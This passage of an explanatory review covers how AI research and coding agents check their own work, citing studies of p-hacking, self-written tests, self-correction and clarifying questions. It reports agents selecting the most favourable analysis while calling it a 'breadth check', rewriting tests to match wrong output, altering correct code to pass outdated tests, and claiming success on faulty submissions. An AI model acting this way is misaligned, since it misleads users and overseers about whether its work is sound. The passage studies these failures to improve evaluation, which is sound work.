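Agents don't reliably notice that they are selecting results. In another test, GPT-6-Luna tried six measures of support for welfare and called this a "breadth check", not a decision driven by results. It then reported the measure with the clearest negative estimate. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which analyses to count. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discarded.

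### Fresh data, fixed plans and replays

An agent can avoid this problem by testing its hypothesis on new data. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen analyses on new datasets with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% were significant. The analyses were sound, and the false findings came from choosing among them after seeing the results. If no new data are available, an agent can set aside part of the old data, explore the rest, and test its chosen hypothesis once on the part it hasn't seen. If it then revises the hypothesis and tests again on the same part, it loses this protection against false findings.

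Fixing the hypothesis and the test in advance also works, but *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this protection depends on committing before the data exist. An agent working with available data can't meet that condition, and a plan it writes after reading the table proves little. POPPER's design agent comes close because it commits to each test after seeing only the column names and descriptions.

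Gunsilius and colleagues offer a third method for analyses that are already finished. They run the agent's code on many random subsamples and sort these by whether the result is at least as favourable as the original. They then restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds and record how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so more often when the result is favourable, they raise the p-value in proportion. In the welfare example, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was favourable as overall, which raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299.

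The table shows how often each approach found a significant effect with GPT-6-Luna, first when the programme had no effect and then when it raised employment by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points.

| Approach | No effect | 6.2 points | 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own p-value | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent's analysis on new data | 4.1–5.9% | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Test chosen in advance | 5% by design | 78.8% | 99.0% |
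| Replay correction, 240 replays | 2.0% | 49.5% | 87.9% |

The replay correction missed half of the smaller effects, so it is a poor substitute for new data. The test chosen in advance had an unfair advantage, because it targeted the one outcome with the main effect. Someone who fixed a plan without knowing where that effect was might have chosen an outcome that the programme didn't change.

### Which methods suit a question about one word

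The e-values and the replay correction both deal with random variation in data. The late-orders question has little of it, because each reading of "late" gives an exact count. The agent doesn't know how the company and the user use the word, and running POPPER would not settle that. Searching 500 hypotheses for surprises would also be excessive. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 240 replays would cost about $400.

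Looking for a counterexample, on the other hand, takes one query, as the LATE mark showed. Writing down what each reading predicts before opening the old report takes even less work. The report should show 12% if reading A is correct, 18% if B is, and 9.5% if C is. If it shows 14%, all three are in doubt, and an agent that wrote down its predictions is less likely to explain the mismatch away.

The agent should also count the definitions it tries. Combining the three readings with choices about whether to include cancelled orders, whether to include returns, and whether the order date or the shipping date decides the year gives 24 definitions. If each of the 23 wrong ones has an independent 5% chance of matching the old report's 12%, there is a 69% chance that at least one will match. If the company has monthly figures, the agent can look for a definition that reproduces January to June and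 then check it against July to December. A definition that fitted the first six months by luck will probably fail on the next six. This check takes only a few queries.

The more demanding methods are worth using when the question is about more than a word. If the manager asks whether a new carrier has made deliveries later, the agent can compare many routes, periods and types of parcel, and some will show a difference by chance. It should therefore define "late" and choose the comparison before looking at the results, or set aside some months of deliveries for a final test.

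## When a check gives false confidence

Suppose the agent decides that "late" means shipped after the required date. To test its query, it makes up five orders, labels each one late or on time by its shipping date, and checks that the query gives the same labels. All five match, so the agent reports "120 late orders, tested". The test could have caught a typing mistake or a reversed comparison, but it could not have shown that the manager wanted delivery dates, because the agent used the same definition to write the query and to label the orders.

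This is a serious objection to a rule of always testing. The agent is no more likely to be right about "late" than it was before the test, but it now states its answer more firmly, and the manager has less reason to question it. An answer marked as a guess would have been more useful. The problem arises even when the agent truthfully reports that it ran the test.

### Coding agents and their own tests

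*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens when a coding agent has only its own checks to rely on. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 programming requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and continues from the code it left after the previous one. It can write and run its own tests. When it submits, hidden tests from the project's developers grade the code, but the agent never learns the result and gets the next request either way. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

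The results include several success rates that are easy to mix up:

| Measure | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | One request, on code that already works, passes its hidden tests | 95% |
| Requests within chains | The hidden tests pass at that step | 66–84%, depending on the model |
| Completed chains | The code passes every hidden test after request 20 | 51% |
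| Completed chains, strict | Every request also passed at its own step, and nothing that worked ever broke | 39% |
| Completed chains, best of eight | At least one of eight attempts completes the chain | 71% |

The rates within chains seem to be low mainly because of inherited failures. In 18.3% of requests, the only tests that failed had already been failing, while 8.6% introduced a new failure.

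Multiplying the success rates of individual requests would by itself produce a drop at least as large as the one from 95% to 51%. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would succeed on all of them only 36% of the time, which is close to the strict rate. The ordinary completion rate is higher because agents sometimes fix an old mistake while working on a later request.

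A controlled comparison gives better evidence that unnoticed mistakes cause further harm. Three models attempted the same requests on code that contained their own mistake and on the developers' correct code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code, although the smallest of the three differences could be due to chance. Who had written the code mattered little, since after agent-written code had passed the hidden tests, the next request succeeded only about one percentage point less often than on the developers' code.

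The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. 59% of the mistakes followed a passing run. A passing run was therefore almost no evidence that the work was right, though the tests may have helped agents fix many errors before that final run.

In a sample of 300 mistaken and 300 correct submissions by five models, the last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success in 61% of the mistaken submissions and 50% of the correct ones. Nearly half of that gap came from one model, but this combination wasn't a sign of correct work for any of the five.

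In one project, GPT-5.6 had added three functions that each worked alone. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to make them work in combination. The agent found the earlier version in the project's history, decided nothing in it needed preserving, and rewrote it. It submitted the rewrite after testing the functions in combination and seeing all 41 of the application's tests pass, but two of the functions no longer worked alone.

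A model re-examined the doubtful cases and attributed about 17% of all the agents' failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. An agent can't write a test for a requirement that the request leaves out. It has the same problem when a manager says "late" without defining it.

Asking another agent to review the finished code helped little. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests. On average they were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Those three accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models'. The model that wrote each wrong implementation had already missed its errors, so they were probably harder to find than errors in wrong code generally.

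### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then gave the agents one piece of outside information. Whenever hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, the agent received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. With one attempt per chain in each condition, chain completion was 51% without the message and 59% with it. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which something that had worked later broke.

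More specific messages worked better. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its mistakes after one bare message and 28.8% after up to four. When the message listed the failing tests, it repaired 44.5% in a single round. Similarly, a manager who replies "the carrier's own list has 180" helps the agent more than one who replies "that's wrong."

The hidden tests never raised a false alarm, though a person might. In a variant with two models, the message also appeared after one in ten correct submissions, and the completion rate fell by at most 2 points. When it appeared after half of them, most of the gain disappeared.

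### How tests pass when the answer is wrong

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied the faults in agents' own tests. The 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure bends or stretches by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it, but in 249 cases the submitted code failed an independent evaluation. AI judges sorted these cases by the faults in the agent's checks, and one case could have several.

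| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 73.1% | The agent tested its code only on a perfect cube, and the code failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | The agent confirmed that a matrix was symmetric, which can also be true in a wrong program |
| Same error in the code and the test | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter and used that meaning in both |
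| Test changed to fit the output | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong result |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | The agent rewrote a formula after its tests had passed and submitted it untested |
| Test too lenient to fail | 4.4% | The agent allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

The last fault is easy to see in a short example with invented numbers:

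```python
expected = 0.0002   # the beam should bend by 0.2 mm
assert abs(result - expected) < 0.001
```

This test accepts any result within 1 mm of the expected 0.2 mm. A program that always returns zero would pass, and so would one that calculates that the beam bends 0.5 mm in the wrong direction.

The percentages describe only failed submissions. Agents that got the right answer may also have tested only a cube, so the figures don't show how much each fault raises the risk of failure. The sorting was also uncertain, because the three initial judges gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

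Running code still helped on average. When DeepSeek V4 Flash could run and revise its programs in a simple set-up, its share of correct solutions doubled from 32.9% to 65.9%. Testing is therefore still worthwhile, though the failures are a reason to doubt what a passing test proves.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried having a second agent do the testing. The tester received the task description and could run the code but not read it. It kept its tests for each new version, and only the tester could approve a submission. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, only 6 of 85 submissions were wrong.

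When the roles were reversed, Fable's first program for one task matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and shapes and found errors. In one test, it shifted the whole boundary of an object by the same amount, but the program moved a point inside by a different amount. Fable's third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

Astra had solved 82.4% of the tasks and Fable 87.1% in a single response, without running code. Neither model could run code when working alone, so some of the improvement may have come from running code and not from having a separate tester.

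### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

An agent can also check its answer by rereading it, without running anything. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, criticise their answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

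Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Part of such a gain is automatic, because the procedure never lets a model change an answer that is already right.

Finding the mistake seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could fix an error once they were given its location. Similarly, the coding agents made better repairs after a message named the failing tests.

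Models are also worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors, such as 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

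The blind spot, the relative drop in a model's success rate when an error is its own rather than a user's, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that didn't reason step by step. At that rate, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would do so only about 28% of the time after its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix these planted errors. They had more trouble with their natural mistakes, catching only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when Tsui presented them as somebody else's.

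More recent work shows that rereading can help when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five newer models to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula was true. Such a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. Rereading removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

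Even a model that detects a conflict may not correct it. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, distinguishes models that can't generate a better hypothesis from models that generate one but don't adopt it.

An agent can reread its query to confirm that the query excludes cancelled orders, because that condition is either there or missing. But rereading gives the agent no new information about what the manager means by "late".

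### Figures that don't answer the question

Merely having data can make a model more willing to answer, as with Su and Cardie's Wikipedia passages. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave twelve models 40 questions that nobody could reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment, whatever its probability.

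| What the model saw | Committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel didn't help the models predict. Their answers scored slightly worse than saying "50%" every time. In a separate test on 24 events, the models committed almost as often with a panel whose figures all came from the wrong date (36.8% of the time) as with a real one (37.6%). With a shorter real panel, they committed 24.5% of the time. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the increase over the shorter panel. Four other models never committed, and three almost always did.

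Most of the answers stayed close to 50%, so the rise to 54.0% is less alarming than it sounds. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. Many of the others were closer to a guess labeled as one than to false certainty, but the client still received a prediction with no real basis.

The rate of committing to an answer fell from 54.0% to 10.2% with a short instruction to decide first whether the question was answerable, but only to 47.6% with an equally long instruction to be thorough.

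Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases came with a panel of irrelevant figures. Each of these had a matching case whose panel did settle the question, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing whenever it saw a panel. After training, it committed to an answer on none of the original 40 questions, even with the full panel, and it still answered every matched question that the data could settle. The 54.0% came from the twelve larger models, so the two results don't compare one model before and after training.

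The training worked well when the prompt format gave the model room to reason, but much less reliably when it did not. Without room to reason, one version trained on 516 of the cases gave a probability for all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and weather.

### What makes a check trustworthy

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a passing check should count. Let $s$ be the probability that the check passes if the guess is right, and $f$ the probability that it passes if the guess is wrong. Then

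$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{s}{f}.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are equal, passing the check is no evidence that the guess is right. For the coding agents in BOBA-Bench, the failure rate was 8.6% overall and 8.3% after a passing run, which implies that $s/f$ is only about 1.04.

A trustworthy check must therefore be able to fail when the guess is wrong. The test on five made-up orders passes whatever the manager meant, so a prior probability of 0.5 for the shipping reading stays at 0.5. Finding 12% in the old report is 18 times as likely if that reading is right as if it is wrong, using the match rates assumed earlier (0.9 and 0.05).

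An agent can check whether a test can fail by running it on a wrong answer. Hamdi and colleagues scored models' tests this way, counting a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected known faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, but only 49.9% of its tests met this standard, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. In the late-orders example, the agent could run its five-order test on the delivery-date query. If that query also passes, the test doesn't distinguish between the two readings.

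Tests can also reject correct work. When four models wrote tests from a BOBA-Bench request alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of those test suites. An agent whose test fails should find out whether the test or the answer is wrong before it changes either. In one chain, two of a project's old tests failed because they were out of date, and Claude Fable 5 changed correct code to make them pass. An old company report may likewise use a definition the company has since dropped.

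A check should also be *independent* of the guess, or repeating it will add little. Suppose that in a share $c$ of the cases where the guess is wrong, the tests contain the same mistake and always pass. In the remaining cases, each test passes by luck with probability $g$, independently of the others. Then the probability that $n$ tests all pass despite a wrong guess is

$$c + (1-c)\,g^n.$$

If $c = 0.3$, $g = 0.5$, and a right guess always passes, one successful test raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.61, and ten raise it to 0.77. Further tests would leave it at about 0.77 because the shared mistake remains. With no shared mistake, ten successful tests would raise the probability to 0.999.

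A separate tester can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share. In the finite element tasks, the tester worked from a detailed description, so it could catch the coder's misreadings. Two agents given only the question "how many orders were late?" may well choose the same default, as 34 of 35 Codex agents did with "volume". A query that someone at the company saved last year is more independent, because the agent's guess couldn't have influenced it.

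Finally, the check has to be relevant to the claim. The values of $s$ and $f$ apply only to one particular claim. The test on five made-up orders is reasonable evidence that the query counts orders shipped late, but it is no evidence that the manager wants that count. POPPER's relevance checker looks for this kind of gap between test and claim before a test runs.

The old report does well on all of these points if it is up to date. Its author didn't know the agent's guess, and it would probably have shown a different figure if the company used the word differently. It is also evidence of how the company uses the word, though not of why this manager is asking.

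## When the data cannot settle the meaning: asking or flagging a guess

If the folder held only the orders table, with no old report, glossary or saved query, the agent could not tell from the data which count of late orders the manager wants. It would have to ask, or guess and say so. Several studies from 2026 tested how well agents handle this choice.

### Tables built to hide the answer

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks in which no check could reveal what the user meant. They are adapted from ordinary data-science tasks, in which an agent trains a statistical model to predict the target column of a table and submits predictions for new cases. In one ordinary task, the agent forecasts hourly bike rentals, and the target column is called `count`. In the ambiguous version, that column is called `val_1`, a second column is called `val_2`, and the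 agent is told only to predict the "value".

The second column is a decoy with the same values as the real target in a different order. In most tasks, a model can predict the decoy about as well as the target. The real target is `val_1` in 31 tasks and `val_2` in 20. Stoisser and colleagues tried six ways of guessing which column was real, including statistical comparisons and asking leading models. These were right 49% to 63% of the time, and with only 51 tasks, none of those rates is reliably different from chance.

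Besides these 51 pairs of clear and ambiguous tasks, the benchmark has 61 pairs in which the target is clear but the ambiguous version omits how submissions will be scored. For example, an agent that has to say whether aerial photos contain a cactus doesn't know whether to submit probabilities or yes/no answers.

Five agents did the tasks with full instructions, with ambiguous instructions and no way to ask, and with ambiguous instructions and one question allowed. Another model, which knew the right target, answered the question truthfully but volunteered nothing else. These are the results for the hidden-target tasks:

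| Agent | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, one question | Score, full instructions | Score, no question | Score, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

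Asking one question recovered between 60% and 90% of the lost score. When the scoring rule was missing, agents lost less, and asking a question recovered most or all of it. But asking didn't help agents that made no real attempt and submitted a constant or a copy of the sample file. GPT-5.4 Nano made such submissions in 49% of runs without a question and 46% with one.

Anyone choosing blindly between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so error rates of 39% to 63% aren't surprising. The more serious problem is that the agents almost never warned the user. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 30%, but only GPT-5.4 ever presented its choice as an assumption the user could change, in 4% of runs. The share of final answers that named the chosen column ranged from 12% for Claude Haiku to 75% for Gemini 3 Flash.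 Naming it helps slightly, but a user who reads "trained on `val_1`" doesn't learn that `val_2` was just as plausible.

In the bike task, Gemini 3 Flash decided that the two columns counted casual and registered customers, so it added them together and predicted the sum. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, and asking one question brought it back to 0.937. The data could not have shown which column was the target, but they could have ruled out this guess. Sorting both columns would have shown that they contained identical values, which is extremely unlikely for two different groups of customers. An agent can therefore rule out some wrong readings by checking the data, even if it still has to ask about the rest.

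### When agents ask

Stoisser and colleagues also tested whether agents ask at the right times. A permissive prompt told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". A strict prompt added that it should ask only if the instructions and data couldn't settle the matter, and that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. Each cell below shows how often the agent asked on ambiguous tasks, then how often it asked on clear ones.

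| Agent | Hidden target, permissive | Hidden target, strict | Hidden scoring, permissive | Hidden scoring, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
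| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

With the permissive prompt, most agents asked about nearly everything. Claude Haiku asked about the user's style preferences in 88% of its runs on clear tasks with a named target. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about the missing scoring rule.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. That is fair for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did well with the strict prompt, especially on hidden targets, and newer models may do better still. A missing scoring rule is probably harder to notice than two columns with meaningless names, because most data scientists and most models have a default way to score a yes/no prediction, so the task looks complete without a rule. "Late" is more like the missing scoring rule, since the shipping date is an obvious default.

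### Counting wrong assumptions and needless questions

An agent that asks too much also wastes the user's time. Dutta and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in simulated conversations and showed that asking at every sign of ambiguity can lower accuracy. Their simulated user has a short list of preferences that together allow only one reading of the request. For the late-orders question, the list might contain only "late means delivered after the promised date".

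If the model answers 120, the simulated user replies with the preference the answer violated. If the model asks what "late" means, the user states the preference. If it asks about something that isn't on the list, such as whether to draw a chart, the user tells it to use its best judgment. The conversation ends when the answer fits the list, or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues count three errors:

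- A *wrong assumption* is a preference that the user had to supply as a correction because the model hadn't asked about it.
- A *repeated question* concerns something that the model has already asked or the user has already explained.
- An *irrelevant question* concerns something that isn't on the list.

An irrelevant question counts for less early in the conversation, when the model knows little. If the request has $I$ sensible readings and the model has settled $r$ of the user's $n$ preferences, the question adds

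$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1-r/n}}$$

to the count. With three readings of "late" and one preference, an irrelevant question adds a third before the model knows the definition and a full point afterwards.

The table shows the average number of errors per conversation for GPT-5.4 with no special instructions, with an instruction to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, and with a tuned prompt. To write the tuned prompt, Dutta and colleagues had a coding assistant look for recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations.

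| Task | Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| General knowledge | Always ask | 59.8% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| General knowledge | Tuned | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Database queries | None | 66.2% | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
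| Database queries | Always ask | 61.7% | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Database queries | Tuned | 68.7% | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Charts | None | 69.5% | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts | Always ask | 70.1% | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| Charts | Tuned | 69.3% | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

Always asking backfired on general knowledge and database queries but worked fairly well for charts, where the possible questions are few and concrete, such as which column goes on which axis. In the bad conversations, the model often drew finer and finer distinctions about a point the user had already settled, or asked for confirmation of something it had understood correctly. The tuned prompt produced the most conversations without errors on all three tasks, but most of its conversations still had at least one error. The conversations used to write the prompt came from the same benchmarks,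 so it may work less well elsewhere.

The method probably underestimates the harm from guesses the AI doesn't flag. The simulated user notices every wrong assumption and corrects it in the next message, so a bad guess only adds one turn to the conversation. A real manager may not notice the mistake and may put the resulting number in a presentation.

The method also gives no credit for an answer that covers several readings. Dutta and colleagues count such an answer as several guesses because they want to measure how efficiently a conversation reaches one reading. An answer that gives 120, 180 and 95, each with its definition, would therefore count as three guesses, even though that one message could tell a manager everything they need.

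### Keeping a list of open questions

An agent can look up facts in a database before deciding what to ask the user, but it may lose track of its questions while doing so. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied a text-to-SQL agent that at each step could explore the database, ask a simulated user a question or submit a query. Claude Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the user. In one set of 171 requests, each request left out an average of 3.6 details that the agent could get only from the user.

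When the agent could choose how many questions to ask, 74.3% of its final queries were right. However, in more than half of those correct cases it had never asked about at least one of the missing details, so it had made a lucky guess or picked a sensible default. Requiring more questions raised accuracy from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. But of the ten questions, an average of 2.9 were about details that didn't matter and 1.8 had no available answer.

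Planning the questions in advance helped less than one might expect because the agent didn't stick to its plan. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked 3.3. After a few replies or a look at the database, it often became confident and wrote the query without asking the remaining questions.

Li and colleagues' method, PlanPool, keeps a ranked list of questions outside the conversation. The agent writes the list after exploring the database. It can then ask a question, drop one that no longer matters or add a new one, but the software doesn't accept a final query until the list is empty.

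| Method | Right answers | Missing details the agent asked about | Right answers with every detail asked about | Questions per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides freely | 74.3% | 73.9% | 33.9% | 2.3 |
| Agent sees all the data at the start | 69.6% | 70.8% | 29.8% | 2.0 |
| Agent told to plan its questions | 79.5% | 80.8% | 42.1% | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 81.3% | 87.5% | 49.1% | 4.2 |

Showing the agent all the data at the start made it ask fewer questions and get fewer answers right. The same happened on the study's two other sets of requests, where accuracy also fell by more than four points. Here again, having data seems to have made a model more likely to commit to an answer, even though the data couldn't supply the missing details.

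PlanPool asked about more of the missing details on all three sets, but on one of them its accuracy was 67.1%, the same as when the agent decided freely. Whether the extra questions were worthwhile there depends on how much one objects to lucky guesses. Li and colleagues argue that such guesses are undesirable because a user with a slightly different intention would have received a wrong answer. This is a good argument against guessing silently, but a weaker one for asking, because stating the assumption would also protect that other user. The study doesn't measure whether the agent stated its assumptions.

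### Asking only when it is worth the trouble

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the value of information to questions for the user. Their system, REVOIR, asks only if

$$V_{\text{ask}} > V_{\text{act}},$$

where $V_{\text{ask}}$ is the expected value of the answer it could give after the user's reply, minus the cost of the exchange, and $V_{\text{act}}$ is the expected value of answering now. To estimate these, a language model lists possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then imagines how a user with each intention would reply to a question, and how good the resulting answer would be. In the question-answering tests, the cost depended on how far the messages exceeded a word limit.

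REVOIR also allows for a user who corrects a wrong answer without being asked. A simplified version for late orders shows why this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's reading is right, $c$ the cost of an exchange with the user, and $q$ the probability that the user notices and corrects a wrong answer. A right answer is worth 1 and an uncorrected wrong one 0. If the user's reply always settles the meaning, then

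$$V_{\text{ask}} = 1-c, \qquad V_{\text{act}} = p + (1-p)\,q\,(1-c).$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1. If the user never notices mistakes ($q = 0$), answering is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the user always notices ($q = 1$), answering is worth 0.95 because the user has to write a second message only when the guess is wrong, so the agent should answer. The two options are equal when $q$ is about 0.89. If weak evidence raises $p$ to 0.8, answering is better as long as $q$ is above about 0.56.

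Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous general-knowledge questions with simulated users. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers almost as good as REVOIR's but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR relied on users' corrections when they were allowed and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods tested with that model needed more. The answers themselves improved modestly. REVOIR's best quality score with Llama was 0.55 when users couldn't correct it, compared with 0.49 for answering immediately and 0.62 for a version of the model that had seen the right answer.

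Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason didn't have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above the "low" setting, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

In a second test, agents planned cooking tasks for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR's prompt included examples of other people's preferences. It satisfied 56% of the preferences, compared with about 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched the agent that always asked, though it asked about one eleventh as many questions.

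REVOIR's estimate of how often users correct mistakes is optimistic. It sets the chance of a correction equal to its estimated chance that its leading guess is wrong, which assumes that users catch every error. That may be reasonable when someone asks for an omelet and sees the milk carton, but not when someone asks for a count. For an answer like "120 orders were late", $q$ is probably close to zero unless the answer itself gives the manager a reason to question it.

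### What a useful flagged guess contains

A good flag makes it easier for the user to notice a wrong reading and correct it. In the late-orders example with the old report, the agent might write:

> 120 orders were late, counting those that shipped after the required date. I used that definition because it matches the 12% in the old report, although the report doesn't define "late". Counting by delivery date gives 180, and the status field gives 95. The delivery-date count is the better one for deciding whether to change carriers.

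The definition comes in the same sentence as the number because people often copy the number and leave out the rest. Explaining why that definition was chosen lets the manager judge the evidence for it, and reject it at once if they know the report came from another department. The other two counts show how much the choice matters and let the manager correct it without a second request.

The manager learns from the last sentence that the purpose of the request would settle the question. This is more useful than "let me know if you meant something else", because a manager who hasn't thought about the definitions may not know whether they did.

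A flag is much weaker when it leaves out the alternatives. The trading-volume reports, for example, named the measure they used but not the one that reversed the result.

The flag should be shorter when the choice of definition matters less. If the manager asks only about the 25% contract limit, the agent can answer "yes, by any of the three definitions in the data" and stop. If there are many possible definitions, the agent should mention only those that would change the manager's decision.

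Giving results for several readings works best when they are quick to compute and easy to compare. An agent forecasting bike rentals could train a model for each column and offer both forecasts, though the benchmark accepts only one. If each model took a day to train, asking the user first would be better. Asking is also better before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending refunds, because the user might read the flag too late.

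### Why constant warnings are easy to ignore

One objection to flagging guesses is that people stop reading warnings that appear on every answer. Such warnings also don't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. Suppose 20% of a system's answers rest on a wrong reading. If it flags everything, a flagged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as any other answer. If it flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, about 67% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of unflagged ones. Users then have a good reason to read the flags and can mostly trust the unflagged answers.

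The *Ambig-DS* figures on asking suggest that some models would find it hard to flag assumptions on ambiguous tasks without also flagging clear ones. If GPT-5.4 flagged assumptions as often as it asked questions, its flags under the permissive prompt would be only about 1.4 times as common on ambiguous tasks, where the target is hidden, as on clear ones. Under the strict prompt, they would be about eight times as common, but two thirds of the ambiguous tasks would have no flag. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro under the strict prompt would flag 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, so users would have good reason to take its flags seriously.

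A specific flag is also harder to ignore than a general one. "This answer may contain errors" could be attached to any answer, but the manager can act on "counting by delivery date gives 180."

All four studies used language models to play the user or answer the agent's questions, so they don't measure how often real people would act on such a flag. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators, who agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But an annotator's job is to judge the answer, so they are likely to read it more carefully than a manager in a hurry.

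### What developers ask of their models

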